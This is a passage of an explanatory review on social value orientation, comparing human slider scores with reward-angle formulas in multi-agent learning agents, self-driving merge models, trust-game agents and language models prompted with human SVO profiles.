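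Noise is the simplest explanation, because someone aiming for the end of a line can only miss inwards. It is also hard to rule out from a single score. Bakker and Dijkstra found that even random answers can produce a score that looks ordinary.

Curved preferences produce in-between scores even when people make no mistakes. If the rate at which someone trades their own payoff for the other person's depends on how much each already has, they may prefer a point partway along a line. Researchers often model this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, as Inukai, Shimodaira and Shiozawa (2022) point out in *Revisiting CES utility functions for distributional preferences*. Someone who maximises one special case, U = s^0.8 · o^0.2, chooses about 97/57 in item 6, about 73/44 in item 4, and an end of the line in the other four. Their score is 16.5°, which no projection-form agent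 gets from a strict preference.

A concern for equality also leads people to choose points between the ends of the lines, such as 75/75 in item 5. Someone who cares only about equality scores 37.48°. An agent with a reward angle of 30° scores within half a degree of that, even though it chooses only endpoints.

Some people's rankings of the four allocations also conflict with the linear formula. In Murphy and colleagues' sample, 13 percent ranked them prosocial (85/85), individualistic (100/50), competitive (85/15), altruistic (50/100). Preferring the prosocial allocation to the individualistic one requires an angle above 23.2°, while preferring the competitive allocation to the altruistic one requires an angle below 22.4°, so no angle gives this ranking. Because the two limits are so close, a small mistake by someone near 23° could produce it, but curved preferences could too.

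*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) provides more direct evidence against the linear formula. In one experiment, 73 students took turns choosing between two allocations and predicting one another's choices. The payoffs were random whole numbers from 1 to 5, which allowed 625 different choices. The researchers compared 476 utility functions, and the best one had seven parameters. It had separate terms for the other's payoff and for being behind or ahead, and an exponent that made payoffs and inequalities nonlinear. Stanley and colleagues conclude that two-dimensional SVO models conflate altruism with social comparison.

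Their exponent was above 1, which makes the ends of a slider line more attractive when applied to the payoffs, but favours a compromise when applied to inequality, because large gaps become disproportionately bad. The experiment therefore doesn't show that curvature causes people's in-between scores. It also compared utility functions that people use to predict others, which is indirect evidence of what they want themselves. The participants were unpaid undergraduates, and the researchers compared the functions in a simplified model without learning to save computation. Still, a formula with only two payoff weights did not perform best even when the researchers penalised extra parameters.

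### Where zero lies

The slider score measures outcomes relative to (50, 50), whereas agents' formulas measure them relative to zero reward. This difference doesn't change how the projection form ranks the options, because the formula is linear and adding a constant to every payoff shifts every option's value equally.

The penalty form is different, as the payoffs in the game Coins show. McKee, Bai and Fiske had people play it with agents. Two players walk around a room collecting coins, each in one player's colour. A player gains 1 for any coin they collect, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. In two of the three studies, the researchers added 2 to each of these payoffs to avoid negative amounts, because people respond more strongly to losses than to equal gains.

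| Coin taken | Original payoffs (self, other) | Outcome angle | Payoffs plus 2 | Outcome angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own colour | (1, 0) | 0° | (3, 2) | 33.7° |
| Other's colour | (1, −2) | −63.4° | (3, 0) | 0° |

Both coins give a penalty-form agent with a target of 0° the same payoff, so its preference depends only on the penalty. Under the original payoffs, a coin of its own colour is exactly on target and the agent prefers it. After the shift, the other player's coin is on target and the agent prefers that one for any positive w. McKee, Bai and Fiske's own agents used the projection form, so this reversal is a derivation, not something they observed. For a projection-form agent at 45°, a coin of its own colour is worth 1.41 more than the other player's both before and after the shift.

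Even with the projection form, adding a constant to the payoffs is sure to preserve the agent's preferences only if the constant is added to every possible outcome. In Coins, a step on which nobody takes a coin still gives both players 0 after the shift. For an agent at 45°, taking the other player's coin was originally worth −0.71, so leaving it was better. After the shift, taking it is worth 2.12, so the agent should take it if nobody else is going to.

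The penalty form also makes the slider score depend on the unit of payment. Suppose an agent has a target of 45° and w = 0.2 per degree, and its rewards are not smoothed. If the software enters the slider's payoffs in cents, from 15 to 100, the penalty is too small to matter in most items. The agent chooses 85/85 in item 1, where this costs it nothing, but takes as much as it can in the other items. It scores 7.82°, which is individualistic. If the software enters the same amounts in dollars, from 0.15 to 1.00, the penalty dominates. On the nine-option version, the same agent then makes the equality seeker's choices and scores 37.48°, which is prosocial.

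### One final allocation or many rewards

A slider choice fixes a final allocation between two people, and the chooser has no later consequences to consider.

An agent instead receives U at every step, and episodes in Madhushani and colleagues' games last at least 1,000 steps. In the projection form, θ also sets the relative weights of the agent's own discounted return and the others'. In that sense the agent, too, weighs one allocation for the whole episode, but the value of a gift depends on its timing.

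Suppose an agent at 45° can either eat an apple now or leave it so that its one co-player gets an extra apple 100 steps later. With γ at 0.99, the co-player's apple counts for only 0.37 as much as the agent's, so the agent eats its own. It would need an angle of about 70° to leave the apple. The slider applies no such discount, so a person at 45° is indifferent to a one-for-one trade. People may also give less weight to a stranger's later gains, but the slider doesn't measure this.

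The penalty form evaluates the smoothed split at each step, not a final allocation. Slider respondents also choose from a list of allocations that shows both payoffs for every option. An agent with either form has no such list and must learn by trial and error which returns its actions can produce, and these depend on what the others do. Two agents with the same θ can therefore end up with very different allocations in different games, even if both have learned perfectly.

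### Where the numbers agree

As a projection-form agent's reward angle θ rises from −90° to 90°, its slider score never falls. An agent that scores higher than another therefore has a larger angle, although many different angles produce the same score.

The categories also stay almost the same. An agent's slider category changes when its own angle passes −23.2°, 22.4° and 66.8°, while the ring's limits are −22.5°, 22.5° and 67.5°. A projection-form agent with an angle between −67.5° and 90° therefore gets the same category from its slider answers as from its own angle, unless that angle is within a degree of one of these limits. This makes a category such as "prosocial" safer to apply to a two-player agent than an angle such as 37°.

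The reward angle and the slider score are exactly equal when the options form a circle and the agent can choose any point on it. A projection-form agent, or a person who follows the linear formula, then picks the point at their own angle, measured from the circle's centre. The slider comes close to this, but respondents move along straight lines between its four basic allocations instead of along the arcs. If item 6 followed the arc from 0° to 45°, an agent at 30° would choose 93.3/75, which is at exactly 30° from the centre. On the straight line, the same agent goes all the way to 85/85, the 45° end.

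With existing slider data, a researcher can instead calculate how agents with different angles would answer the six items and look for the angles that reproduce a person's score. This puts the person and the agent on the same scale, but any angle between 23.2° and 45° would produce a score of 37.09°.

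## How agents trained with different angles behave

The reward formula defines an agent's goal but does not determine how the agent learns to behave alongside other learning agents. In three studies published between 2020 and 2023, researchers trained agents with different angles and recorded how they behaved. The agents were small neural networks that learned a single game from scratch.

### Uniform and mixed populations

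In 2020, McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in HarvestPatch and Cleanup, using the penalty form. They drew five agents from the population for each episode, so each agent played in many groups during training.

In the uniform populations, all 30 agents had the same angle. For each game, the researchers trained four such populations at each of 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations per game, drawing each agent's angle from a normal distribution with an average of 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° or 75°. The standard deviation was between 5.6° and 11.3°, so angles within a population varied fairly little. Even at the widest spread around 45°, about two-thirds of the agents had angles between 34° and 56°.

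The table shows the total reward from the environment at the end of training and how equally the agents shared it. An equality score of 1 means all agents earned the same, and 0 means one agent earned everything.

| Population | Average angle | HarvestPatch: return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
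| Uniform | 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed | 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed | 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The totals probably cover all 30 agents rather than a group of five. The median agent's return averaged 15.8 across the uniform HarvestPatch populations. At 45°, where the agents shared almost equally, the total of 666 works out to 22 each for 30 agents. Divided among five, it would be 133 each, far too high to fit that median. An average altruist in HarvestPatch therefore earned about 0.05 per step, not the 0.3 that dividing by five would give. This lower figure strengthens the case that the penalty weight applies per radian.

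Agents at 0° began by hitting one another with the penalty beam, which made their returns negative. They learned to stop, but not to spare the last apple in a patch or to clean the river. Uniform populations at 45° did little better in Cleanup. With a 45° target, the penalty form favours an equal split, and a group in which nobody collects anything is already equal.

### Why the altruists' rewards were so unequal

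Populations made up entirely of altruists earned the largest total in HarvestPatch, an average of about 52 per agent, but a few agents collected most of it. If the median agents at 0° and 45° earned roughly their populations' averages, the median altruist earned only about 6, compared with about 20 for a selfish agent.

McKee and colleagues explain this as a division of labour. Most of the altruists supported the group and collected little, while a few specialised in taking the reward, against their own target. The form of the penalty favours this arrangement. Suppose five players all have a target of 90°. If they share equally, each has an outcome angle of 45° and misses the target by 45°, for a total of 225°. If one player collects everything, the other four meet the target and the collector misses it by 90°, so the total is only 90°.

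The same calculation gives a different result at lower angles.

| Target of all five players | Total miss if they share equally | Total miss if one collects everything |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 225° | 90° |
| 75° | 150° | 135° |
| 60° | 75° | 180° |

Concentrating the reward hardly reduces the total miss at 75° and more than doubles it at 60°. Each agent maximises its own reward, not the group's total, so these sums don't predict exactly what a group will learn. But they suggest that a lower target would make concentration less attractive even if all the agents had the same angle.

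### Average angle and diversity

McKee and colleagues concluded that diversity solved the altruists' problem. Across all mixed populations, median returns averaged 27.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 in Cleanup, compared with 15.8 and 4.2 across all uniform ones. Both differences were statistically significant. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) repeats the conclusion and adds that evolution may select for such diversity, given how well diverse populations do.

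However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of diversity from that of the average angle. The researchers trained no uniform populations between 45° and 90°, but two of the five averages used for mixed populations, 60° and 75°, are in that range. Populations with those two averages earned over 99 percent of the mixed populations' total return in Cleanup. The mixed populations may have done better because many of them had angles at which agents cooperate without being extreme altruists. A uniform population at 75° might have done just as well.

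Mixed and uniform populations both exist at only one average angle, 45°, and comparing them there gives little sign that diversity helps. In HarvestPatch, the mixed populations earned 764 and the uniform ones 666. This difference could easily be due to chance, because the mixed populations' returns had a standard deviation of 236 and there were only four uniform populations. In Cleanup, the returns were 6 and 1 for 30 agents, so both kinds failed. Equality was slightly lower in the mixed populations in HarvestPatch and clearly lower in Cleanup.

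A better test of diversity compares mixed populations with the same average angle but different spreads. McKee and colleagues did this with a regression. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread went with a slightly higher median return when the average angle was high (p = 0.03). They found no such effect in Cleanup (p = 0.30), where mixed populations had looked best. The spreads differed by less than six degrees, so the test could have missed a larger effect that appears only with wider differences in spread.

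In 2025, Guo and colleagues filled part of the gap by training agents with the penalty form at five angles, including 67.5°, with the same angle for every agent in a group. The table shows the group's return in six of their nine games.

| Game | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 | 60 | 160 | 162 | 162 |
| Harvest (open map) | 80 | 69 | 68 | 238 | 255 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 0 | 51 | 1,060 | 1,411 |
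| Cooperative mining | 210 | 208 | 416 | 630 | 648 |
| Gift refinement | 104 | 105 | 105 | 107 | 228 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma arena | 23 | 23 | 24 | 35 | 53 |

In Cleanup, raising the angle from 45° to 67.5° increased the group's return about twentyfold, even though all agents had the same angle. This supports the suspicion that the average angle explains much of the 2020 result. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Guo and colleagues trained no mixed groups and used a different learning algorithm and a larger penalty weight than the 2020 study. Their table also shows only the group's return, which could be split very unequally among the agents.

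Their results also show that more altruism does not always help the group. In the open Harvest game, agents at 90° left more apples on the map than agents trained on a common reward (38 compared with 24), but earned less (255 compared with 420). Guo and colleagues suggest that altruistic agents leave apples for others, but nobody collects them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma arena, even the 90° agents earned only 53, while agents trained only on their own reward earned 144.

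A designer who wants a more equal split can also reward equality directly. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, gave agents a reward with one parameter for the weight on others and another for inequality. They computed this reward from the agents' long-run returns instead of their rewards at each step, so that taking turns would not count as inequality. In Cleanup and Harvest, these agents earned more and shared more equally than standard agents and inequity-averse ones. Wei and colleagues think the altruistic part led agents to contribute to the public good and the fairness part led them to share the work. They didn't compare their agents with a mixed population, but their result suggests that diversity is not the only way to avoid the altruists' division of labour.

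### An agent's angle and its own behaviour

A population's return is weak evidence of whether a particular agent acts on its angle. McKee and colleagues examined this in one mixed population per game, chosen at random from those that had done well. Both populations had a mean angle of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°, so most of the angles lay between 60° and 90°. They recorded 100 episodes in each game.

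An agent's target angle predicted the outcomes it experienced. If one agent's target was 10° higher than another's, its outcome angle was about 15° higher in HarvestPatch and 21° higher in Cleanup. The outcome angles were still mostly below the targets, which McKee and colleagues take to mean that agents acted somewhat more selfishly than expected from their target angles.

Part of this shortfall is unavoidable. In a group of five, the average outcome angle can't exceed 72° unless someone's reward is negative. It reaches 72° only when one player collects everything, which puts that player at 0° and the other four at 90°. If all five share equally, the average is 45°. A population with an average target of 75° must therefore fall short on average.

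Agents with higher angles also did more of the things that help a group. In Cleanup, an agent with a target 10° higher removed about 17 more units of pollution per episode. It was also more likely to leave the orchard for the river while apples were still in view. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher angles kept farther from others, which reduced the risk that several of them would strip the same patch. They were also more likely to spare the last apple in a patch. A target 10° higher added about 0.07 to an abstention score that ran from 0 to 1.

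The designers did not reward any of these habits directly. The agents learned them because of how cleaning and harvesting affect the game, which is good evidence that the angle can shape behaviour over a long episode. However, this evidence comes only from altruistic angles in two populations that were already successful.

### Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Madhushani and colleagues tested a wider range of games in 2023, using the projection form. In three of them, two players walk around a map collecting green tokens for cooperation and red tokens for defection. When one hits the other with a beam, the proportions of tokens they hold determine their payoffs. The players then start collecting again, so they can meet many times in an episode. In each game, the researchers trained four agents together, with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°.

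The table shows a player's own payoffs. The last two columns, calculated from these payoffs, show the angles at which cooperating is the better reply if the players meet only once.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only I cooperate | Only I defect | Both defect | Cooperate with a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | above 33.7° | above 14.0° |
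| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | above 63.4° | above −21.8° |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | above −26.6° | never below 90° |

For example, against a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with angle θ gets a reward of 3 · cos θ + 3 · sin θ for cooperating and 5 · cos θ for defecting. Cooperating gives the higher reward when tan θ is above 2/3, which means an angle above 33.7°.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent's best choice depends on the other player's choice only if its angle is between 14.0° and 33.7°. All four trained angles lie outside this range. Defecting is always better at −15° and 0°, and cooperating is always better at 60° and 75°. This fits Madhushani and colleagues' observation that their agents learned to cooperate or defect regardless of what the other player did. Even an agent within this range would not reciprocate, because it does best by defecting against cooperators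 and cooperating with defectors.

In Stag Hunt, the best reply at all four angles is to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. The angle changes how much risk an agent should accept. A selfish agent should cooperate if the chance that the other will cooperate is above 50 percent. At 60°, 18 percent is enough, while at −15° the agent needs 68 percent.

In all three games, agents with higher angles collected a larger share of green tokens. Agents trained without an angle all collected similar shares. Angle had a similar effect in Externality Mushrooms, the five-player game in which red mushrooms feed only the eater and blue ones feed only the others. The researchers added a fifth agent at 90° for this game. Agents with low angles ate mostly red mushrooms and sometimes orange ones, which cost the eater 0.1 and can destroy red mushrooms. Agents with high angles ate more green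 and blue ones. This fits the immediate payoffs, since blue mushrooms become more rewarding than red ones at 53°, which lies between the study's selfish and prosocial angles.

### Learning from varied partners

Madhushani and colleagues then asked whether other agents benefit from training against such varied partners. They froze the agents with different angles and trained a new, selfish learner against them. They trained another learner against only selfish partners. They tested both learners against unfamiliar players, including some that always cooperate, some that always defect, and some that cooperate until the other player defects.

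Scores run from 0 to 1. In each test, 1 stands for the best agent in the comparison and 0 for the worst.

| Game | Learner trained with varied angles | Learner trained with selfish partners | Ordinary selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 |

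Varied partners helped slightly in Stag Hunt, made almost no difference in Externality Mushrooms and lowered scores in the other two games. When the researchers also had learners face earlier, less skilled versions of their partners, learners trained with varied angles did worse in all four games. The differences are mostly small, and each score is an average of only three training runs.

In Stag Hunt, the learner gained something from training with varied partners. It cooperated with cooperators and defected against defectors, while the learner trained with selfish partners always defected. In Chicken, the learner trained with varied partners adapted in the opposite direction, as the payoffs require, but its overall score was still lower. Madhushani and colleagues note that most test players in Chicken tended to defect, which gave the learner few chances to benefit.

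In the Prisoner's Dilemma, training with different angles produced partners that were more or less generous, but none that responded to how the learner treated them. A selfish learner's best reply to partners that always cooperate or always defect is to defect, so the learner trained with these varied partners always defected. It then did poorly against test players that return cooperation, as many people do. This doesn't explain the whole result, because the learner trained with selfish partners also always defected and still scored higher. Madhushani and colleagues found this surprising and didn't explain it.

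### How people respond to the agents

In 2022, McKee, Bai and Fiske tested whether people notice an agent's angle by having 501 people play Coins with agents trained at 0° or 45°. Each agent came in two versions, one that always followed its learned policy and one that made a random move half the time. The researchers expected the angle to affect how warm an agent seemed and the random moves to affect how competent it seemed.

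Agents trained at 0° learned to collect every coin they could. Under the original payoffs, the losses that two such agents cause each other cancel out their gains, so together they earn about nothing. Agents trained at 45° collected fewer coins but learned to leave the other player's coins alone, so their joint return rose.

After each round, people rated how warm and how well-intentioned the other player seemed. The table shows the average of these two ratings on a five-point scale, which evidently runs from 0 to 4.

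| Study | People | Agents at 0° | Agents at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: original payoffs, 12 rounds | 101 | 0.75 | 2.52 |
| 2: every payoff raised by 2, 12 rounds | 99 | 0.79 | 2.48 |
| 3: raised payoffs, one round before rating | 301 | 0.79 | 2.14 |

The difference was more than one point in every study, even after a single round of about a minute. In the first two studies, people also rated the selfish agents as somewhat more competent than the prosocial ones. Some participants felt guilty about taking coins from an agent at 45°, and one wrote about wanting to delete a selfish agent's code.

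People preferred the warmer agents. In Studies 1 and 2, they compared the agents in pairs and favoured both versions at 45° over both versions at 0°. Between the two selfish versions, they preferred the one that made random moves, which makes sense because random moves make a selfish player worse at taking other people's coins. In Study 1, each extra point of warmth multiplied the odds of preferring an agent by 2.23, while each extra point of competence multiplied them by 0.78.

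Warmth and competence ratings predicted people's preferences better than their scores did, explaining about 44 percent of the variation compared with 36 percent. The ratings also predicted preferences better than the identities of the two agents being compared. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the same person gave the ratings and the preferences within minutes, and someone annoyed by a round might have given the agent low marks on everything.

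In Study 3, each person played one round with an agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Each extra point of warmth multiplied the odds of staying with the agent by 2.10. Prosocial agents were rated 1.35 points warmer than selfish ones, which corresponds to odds about 2.7 times as high. For example, if half of the people stayed with a selfish agent, about 73 percent would stay with a prosocial one.

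People may also have stayed with these agents for the money, because with the raised payoffs, an agent that took only its own coins was also the more profitable partner. Warmth still predicted the choice when the researchers controlled for people's scores, but a score from one short round only roughly indicates how much someone would earn with that partner. The choice therefore shows that people wanted to play with these agents again, but not that they valued kindness for its own sake.

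### Visible behaviour and a lasting trait

These results show that people can notice and act on the difference between agents trained at 0° and 45°, but not that they can perceive the angle itself. Under the projection form, taking the other player's coin is worth cos θ − 2 · sin θ in immediate reward, which is positive below 26.6° and negative above it. If agents learn to act on these values, those at 30° and 60° will both leave the other player's coins alone, and people will have little reason to rate one warmer than the other. Guo and colleagues' agents used the penalty form, but they also earned almost the same in Coins at 45°, 67.5° and 90°.

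An agent following a simple rule, such as "take only coins of your own colour", would probably also seem warm, even though it gave no weight to anyone's reward. The warmth ratings describe how people interpret an agent's behaviour, and the same behaviour can have different causes.

A trait should also persist when the situation changes. McKee, Bai and Fiske trained each agent only against copies of itself, in rooms of varying size, yet the difference between the two angles remained when the agents played with people. This is evidence that some of the agents' behaviour is consistent across partners.

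None of the three studies tested whether an agent behaves consistently across games. Researchers trained separate agents for each game, so an agent at 75° in Stag Hunt and one at 75° in Chicken had the same angle but different networks and experience. Psychologists, by contrast, retest the same person. A comparable test would be to train an agent in one game, stop its learning, and see whether it is still considerate in another game where helping requires different actions.

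In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the effect of one angle varied widely between games, even though they trained a new agent for each. Agents trained at 45° earned 99 percent of the 90° agents' return in Coins but less than 4 percent in Cleanup. A person with a constant preference might also help in one situation but not in another where helping requires a larger sacrifice or depends on what others do.

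## Fitting the angle to human behaviour

Psychologists can measure a person's angle with a slider test, but researchers can also infer it from behaviour. They assume that the person acts to maximise a reward that includes the angle, then look for the angle that best explains what the person did. If the formula describes people well, this angle should predict the person's next move. If the angle also captures a trait, it should agree with the person's slider score.

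### Estimating a driver's angle

*Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to traffic. A self-driving car that has to merge must predict whether the driver in the next lane will make room. The researchers assume that each driver maximises the projection form, with weight cos θ on their own reward and sin θ on the other driver's. These rewards depend on factors such as delay, comfort and the distance between cars. The researchers learned the rewards from recordings of human drivers through inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the reward that would make the observed behaviour close to optimal.

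With the rewards in place, the program estimates a driver's angle in three steps:

1. For each of several candidate angles, it calculates the path the driver would take. It assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which no driver could do better by changing only their own path.
2. It compares each predicted path with the path the driver actually took. The closer the two are, the more likely the candidate angle.
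3. It repeats the comparison as the cars move, so the estimate can change during a single merge.

In a simulation, the other car had a true angle of 80°. The estimate of that angle was inaccurate while the cars were far apart, converged on the true value when they had to negotiate the merge, and drifted away afterwards. This is expected because a driver whose choices affect nobody else drives the same way at any angle. But the simulated car was designed to follow the formula, so the test can't show that human drivers follow it.

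### The gain in prediction

The human data are recordings of 92 merges on US Highway 101. The table shows the mean squared error of the predicted positions. The baseline treats other cars as moving obstacles that stay in their lane, so it does not model interaction. The last column is calculated from the errors.

| Model of the drivers | Error | Reduction from baseline | Reduction from selfish drivers |
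|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 1.000 | | |
| Interaction, everyone at 0° | 0.947 | 5% | |
| Interaction, best constant angle for each merge | 0.821 | 18% | 13% |
| Interaction, angle updated during the merge | 0.753 | 25% | 20% |

Part of the paper's main result, the 25 percent reduction in error, comes from simply modelling the interaction. The comparison with selfish drivers isolates the angle's contribution, which is 20 percent. These errors are squared, so the 25 percent reduction equals a drop of about 13 percent in the typical distance from the true position.

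Adding the angle therefore improves the predictions, but it also gives the model a number to adjust for each driver, and almost any sensible number of this kind might help. None of the four models compared has a different adjustable quantity, such as the driver's impatience.

### Whether a merge reveals a trait

The estimate for a single driver can change within one merge. The recordings therefore fit poorly with *Predicting people's driving personalities*, an article from the researchers' own laboratory, MIT CSAIL, which treats the estimates as a matter of personality. In the merge that Schwarting and colleagues describe in most detail, the driver in the main lane first looks selfish and leaves no gap. About three seconds later, the driver drops back and the estimate becomes more prosocial. Once the other car is in, the driver closes the gap and looks selfish again.

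According to De Matos Fernandes and colleagues, the slider's central premise is that it captures a stable trait, and scores in their panel were fairly stable over months. Letting the angle change during a single highway merge reduced the error by a further 8 percent compared with the best constant angle.

Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than other drivers (p < 0.002). The same person can merge on one trip and make room for someone on the next, so this difference probably reflects the situation more than the driver's personality. Consistent with this, the researchers suggest that a self-driving car's angle could change with the situation and become more competitive during a merge.

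An estimated angle also depends on the rewards assumed in the model. Suppose that, in the model, making room lowers a driver's own reward by 2 units and raises the merging driver's by 4. If the driver makes room, the estimated angle will be above 26.6°. But a driver who is in no hurry and dislikes having another car close by may gain from dropping back, and would then do so even at 0°. *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario* (2023) addresses this problem by giving each driver two hidden parameters, one for personal goals and one for cooperativeness.

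*SocialDriveGen* (2025), a system for generating traffic scenarios, raises two further objections. A single angle can't distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one who cares little about anyone, including themselves. Drivers usually don't know where others want to go, so they can realistically give weight only to others' safety and comfort.

Who goes first may also depend on where the cars are and how fast they are moving. *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2023) examines this with nine pairs of people in a symmetric merge, varying the cars' starting positions and speeds. Such an experiment can show how much of the outcome is due to these conditions before researchers attribute the rest to the drivers' preferences.

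The direct test would be to compare drivers' slider scores with the angles estimated from their driving, but Schwarting and colleagues report no slider scores. In *Social values behind the wheel*, Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues (2026) measured drivers' SVO in a survey and asked how likely they would be to speed in various urban scenes. In the West Midlands, a stronger prosocial orientation weakened the link between risky driving habits and stated speeding. In Athens, it mainly strengthened the link between speeding tendencies and stated speeding, and in Valencia the evidence was less consistent. The study relied on drivers' own statements rather than observed driving, but its results give little reason to expect one simple relation between a survey score and behaviour on the road.

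*SocialTraj* (2025), a later system for predicting vehicles' paths, derives each vehicle's angle from the ratio of expected individual and global rewards in its past interactions. This is closer to an outcome angle than to an orientation, because a driver's past rewards also depend on what other drivers did. *SocialTraj* assumes only that social preferences stay consistent over limited periods.

### People and learning agents in a trust game

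Another approach is to put a social preference into an agent's reward and see whether the agent learns to behave as people do. *Reinforcement Learning, Social Value Orientation, and Decision Making* (Duggins, Stewart and Eliasmith, 2022) does this with the Trust Game. On each of five turns, an investor receives ten coins and passes some to a trustee. The trustee receives three times that number and decides how many coins to return.

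Their agents' reward on each turn follows Ackermann and colleagues' formula, with weight α on the other player's coins and β on the difference between the two players' coins. Selfish ("proself") agents had α = β = 0, while each prosocial agent got random values between 0 and 0.5. With both weights at 0.25, the middle of this range, an agent values the other's coin at two-thirds of its own when it is ahead and at nothing when it is behind, so no single angle describes it.

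The researchers recruited people online to play 30 games, alternating between the two roles. The opponents were programs that responded generously to generosity and greedily to greed. Some participants could profit by exploiting their opponents, while others did best by being consistently generous. Afterwards, 83 people said they had tried to earn as much as possible for themselves, and 115 said they had aimed for a high score for both players.

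One type of agent was a neural network, and the other chose actions by recalling similar past situations. The table shows how prosocial players differed from proself players in the last three games.

| Prosocial compared with proself players | People | Neural-network agents | Memory-based agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of available coins transferred | +0.15 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Chance of returning under a fifth of the coins on the last turn | −16 points | −34 points | −22 points |

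All the differences go in the same direction in people and agents. The last turn is especially informative because the trustee can no longer get anything in return for giving coins back. On that turn, returning a coin increases the reward of a trustee who is ahead only if α + 2β is above 1. If the weights were spread evenly over their range, about a quarter of the prosocial agents would meet this condition, which roughly matches the agents' results.

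The agents' behaviour matched people's less well in the details. Prosocial agents matched prosocial people's choices no better than proself agents did. Many agents returned more than half of their coins as trustee, which people rarely did. Agents also needed 200 to 400 games to develop a coherent strategy, compared with about 15 for people.

Games with greedy trustees exposed a fault in the reward. Prosocial people occasionally invested everything with such a trustee, then stopped investing when nothing came back. Prosocial agents kept investing a little because of the reward formula. If a trustee returns nothing, an agent with both weights at 0.25 gets the highest reward on that turn by investing two coins, because this brings the two players' totals closer together. People became less generous when a partner behaved badly, but the agent's weights stay fixed.

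Duggins and colleagues did not tune the weights to match people, so a better fit may be possible. How they classified people is a larger problem for a claim about SVO. Participants described their aim after playing, and someone who had just been generous would naturally say they had wanted both players to do well. The description may therefore summarise the behaviour it is supposed to explain. A slider score taken before the game would have avoided this.

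### An angle in a prompt

A third approach uses large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers describe a social preference in the prompt (the text given to the model) and ask the model to play accordingly.

Giving a language model an angle as input is very different from building the angle into a learning agent's reward. An angle in the reward shapes the agent's network through training, whereas the input leaves the language model's network unchanged. The model's response depends on what it learned from its training text about how people with that angle behave. Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) point out in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* that language models have no natural counterpart to reward when they play games.

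A reward angle fixes how much one player's reward counts relative to another's, but writing "30°" in a prompt does not. The angle in a prompt can also be changed without retraining.

### Human profiles in the Centipede Game

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the slider answers of human participants. The models then played the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game. A shared pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. The player who ends the game gets three-quarters of the pot, and the other gets the rest. If neither player ends it in six turns, both get nothing in the "zero-end" version and 140 points each in the "fair-end" version.

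A selfish player who expects the other to be equally selfish takes on the first turn. The next table shows how a player's angle changes this choice, with the player's own payoff listed first. The angles are calculated from the projection form, on the assumption for the first five turns that the other player will take on the next turn.

| Turn | Take | Pass | Passing is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30/10 | 20/60 | above 11.3° |
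| 2 | 60/20 | 30/90 | above 23.2° |
| 3 | 90/30 | 40/120 | above 29.1° |
| 4 | 120/40 | 50/150 | above 32.5° |
| 5 | 150/50 | 60/180 | above 34.7° |
| 6, fair-end | 180/60 | 140/140 | above 26.6° |
| 6, zero-end | 180/60 | 0/0 | never between 0° and 90° |

The human data came from an earlier experiment with 164 people in the zero-end game and 162 in the fair-end game. The sample contained 56 different sets of slider answers. For each set, the researchers prompted each model with the six choices, the resulting score and its category, and told it either to act accordingly or to predict what such a person would do. They averaged each model's responses over the 56 sets, giving common sets more weight.

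The model's error is the average difference, over the six turns, between its probability of taking and people's. An error of 0.32 means a typical difference of 32 percentage points.

| | Zero-end game | Fair-end game |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without a profile | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Average error with profiles | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Average reduction per model | 25% | 36% |
| Models still worse than a random player | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Nano, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.5-9B |

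The random player takes with a probability of 50 percent on every turn. Only Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4 Mini matched human behaviour more closely than the random player in both games. The random player is hard to beat because it is never more than 50 percentage points off, while a model that almost always takes can be off by much more.

Averaging over profiles can similarly reduce the error even if a model matches behaviours to the wrong profiles, because taking with some profiles and passing with others moves its average towards the middle. Because the comparison is with the whole group, it also doesn't show whether a model given one person's slider answers can predict that person's play.

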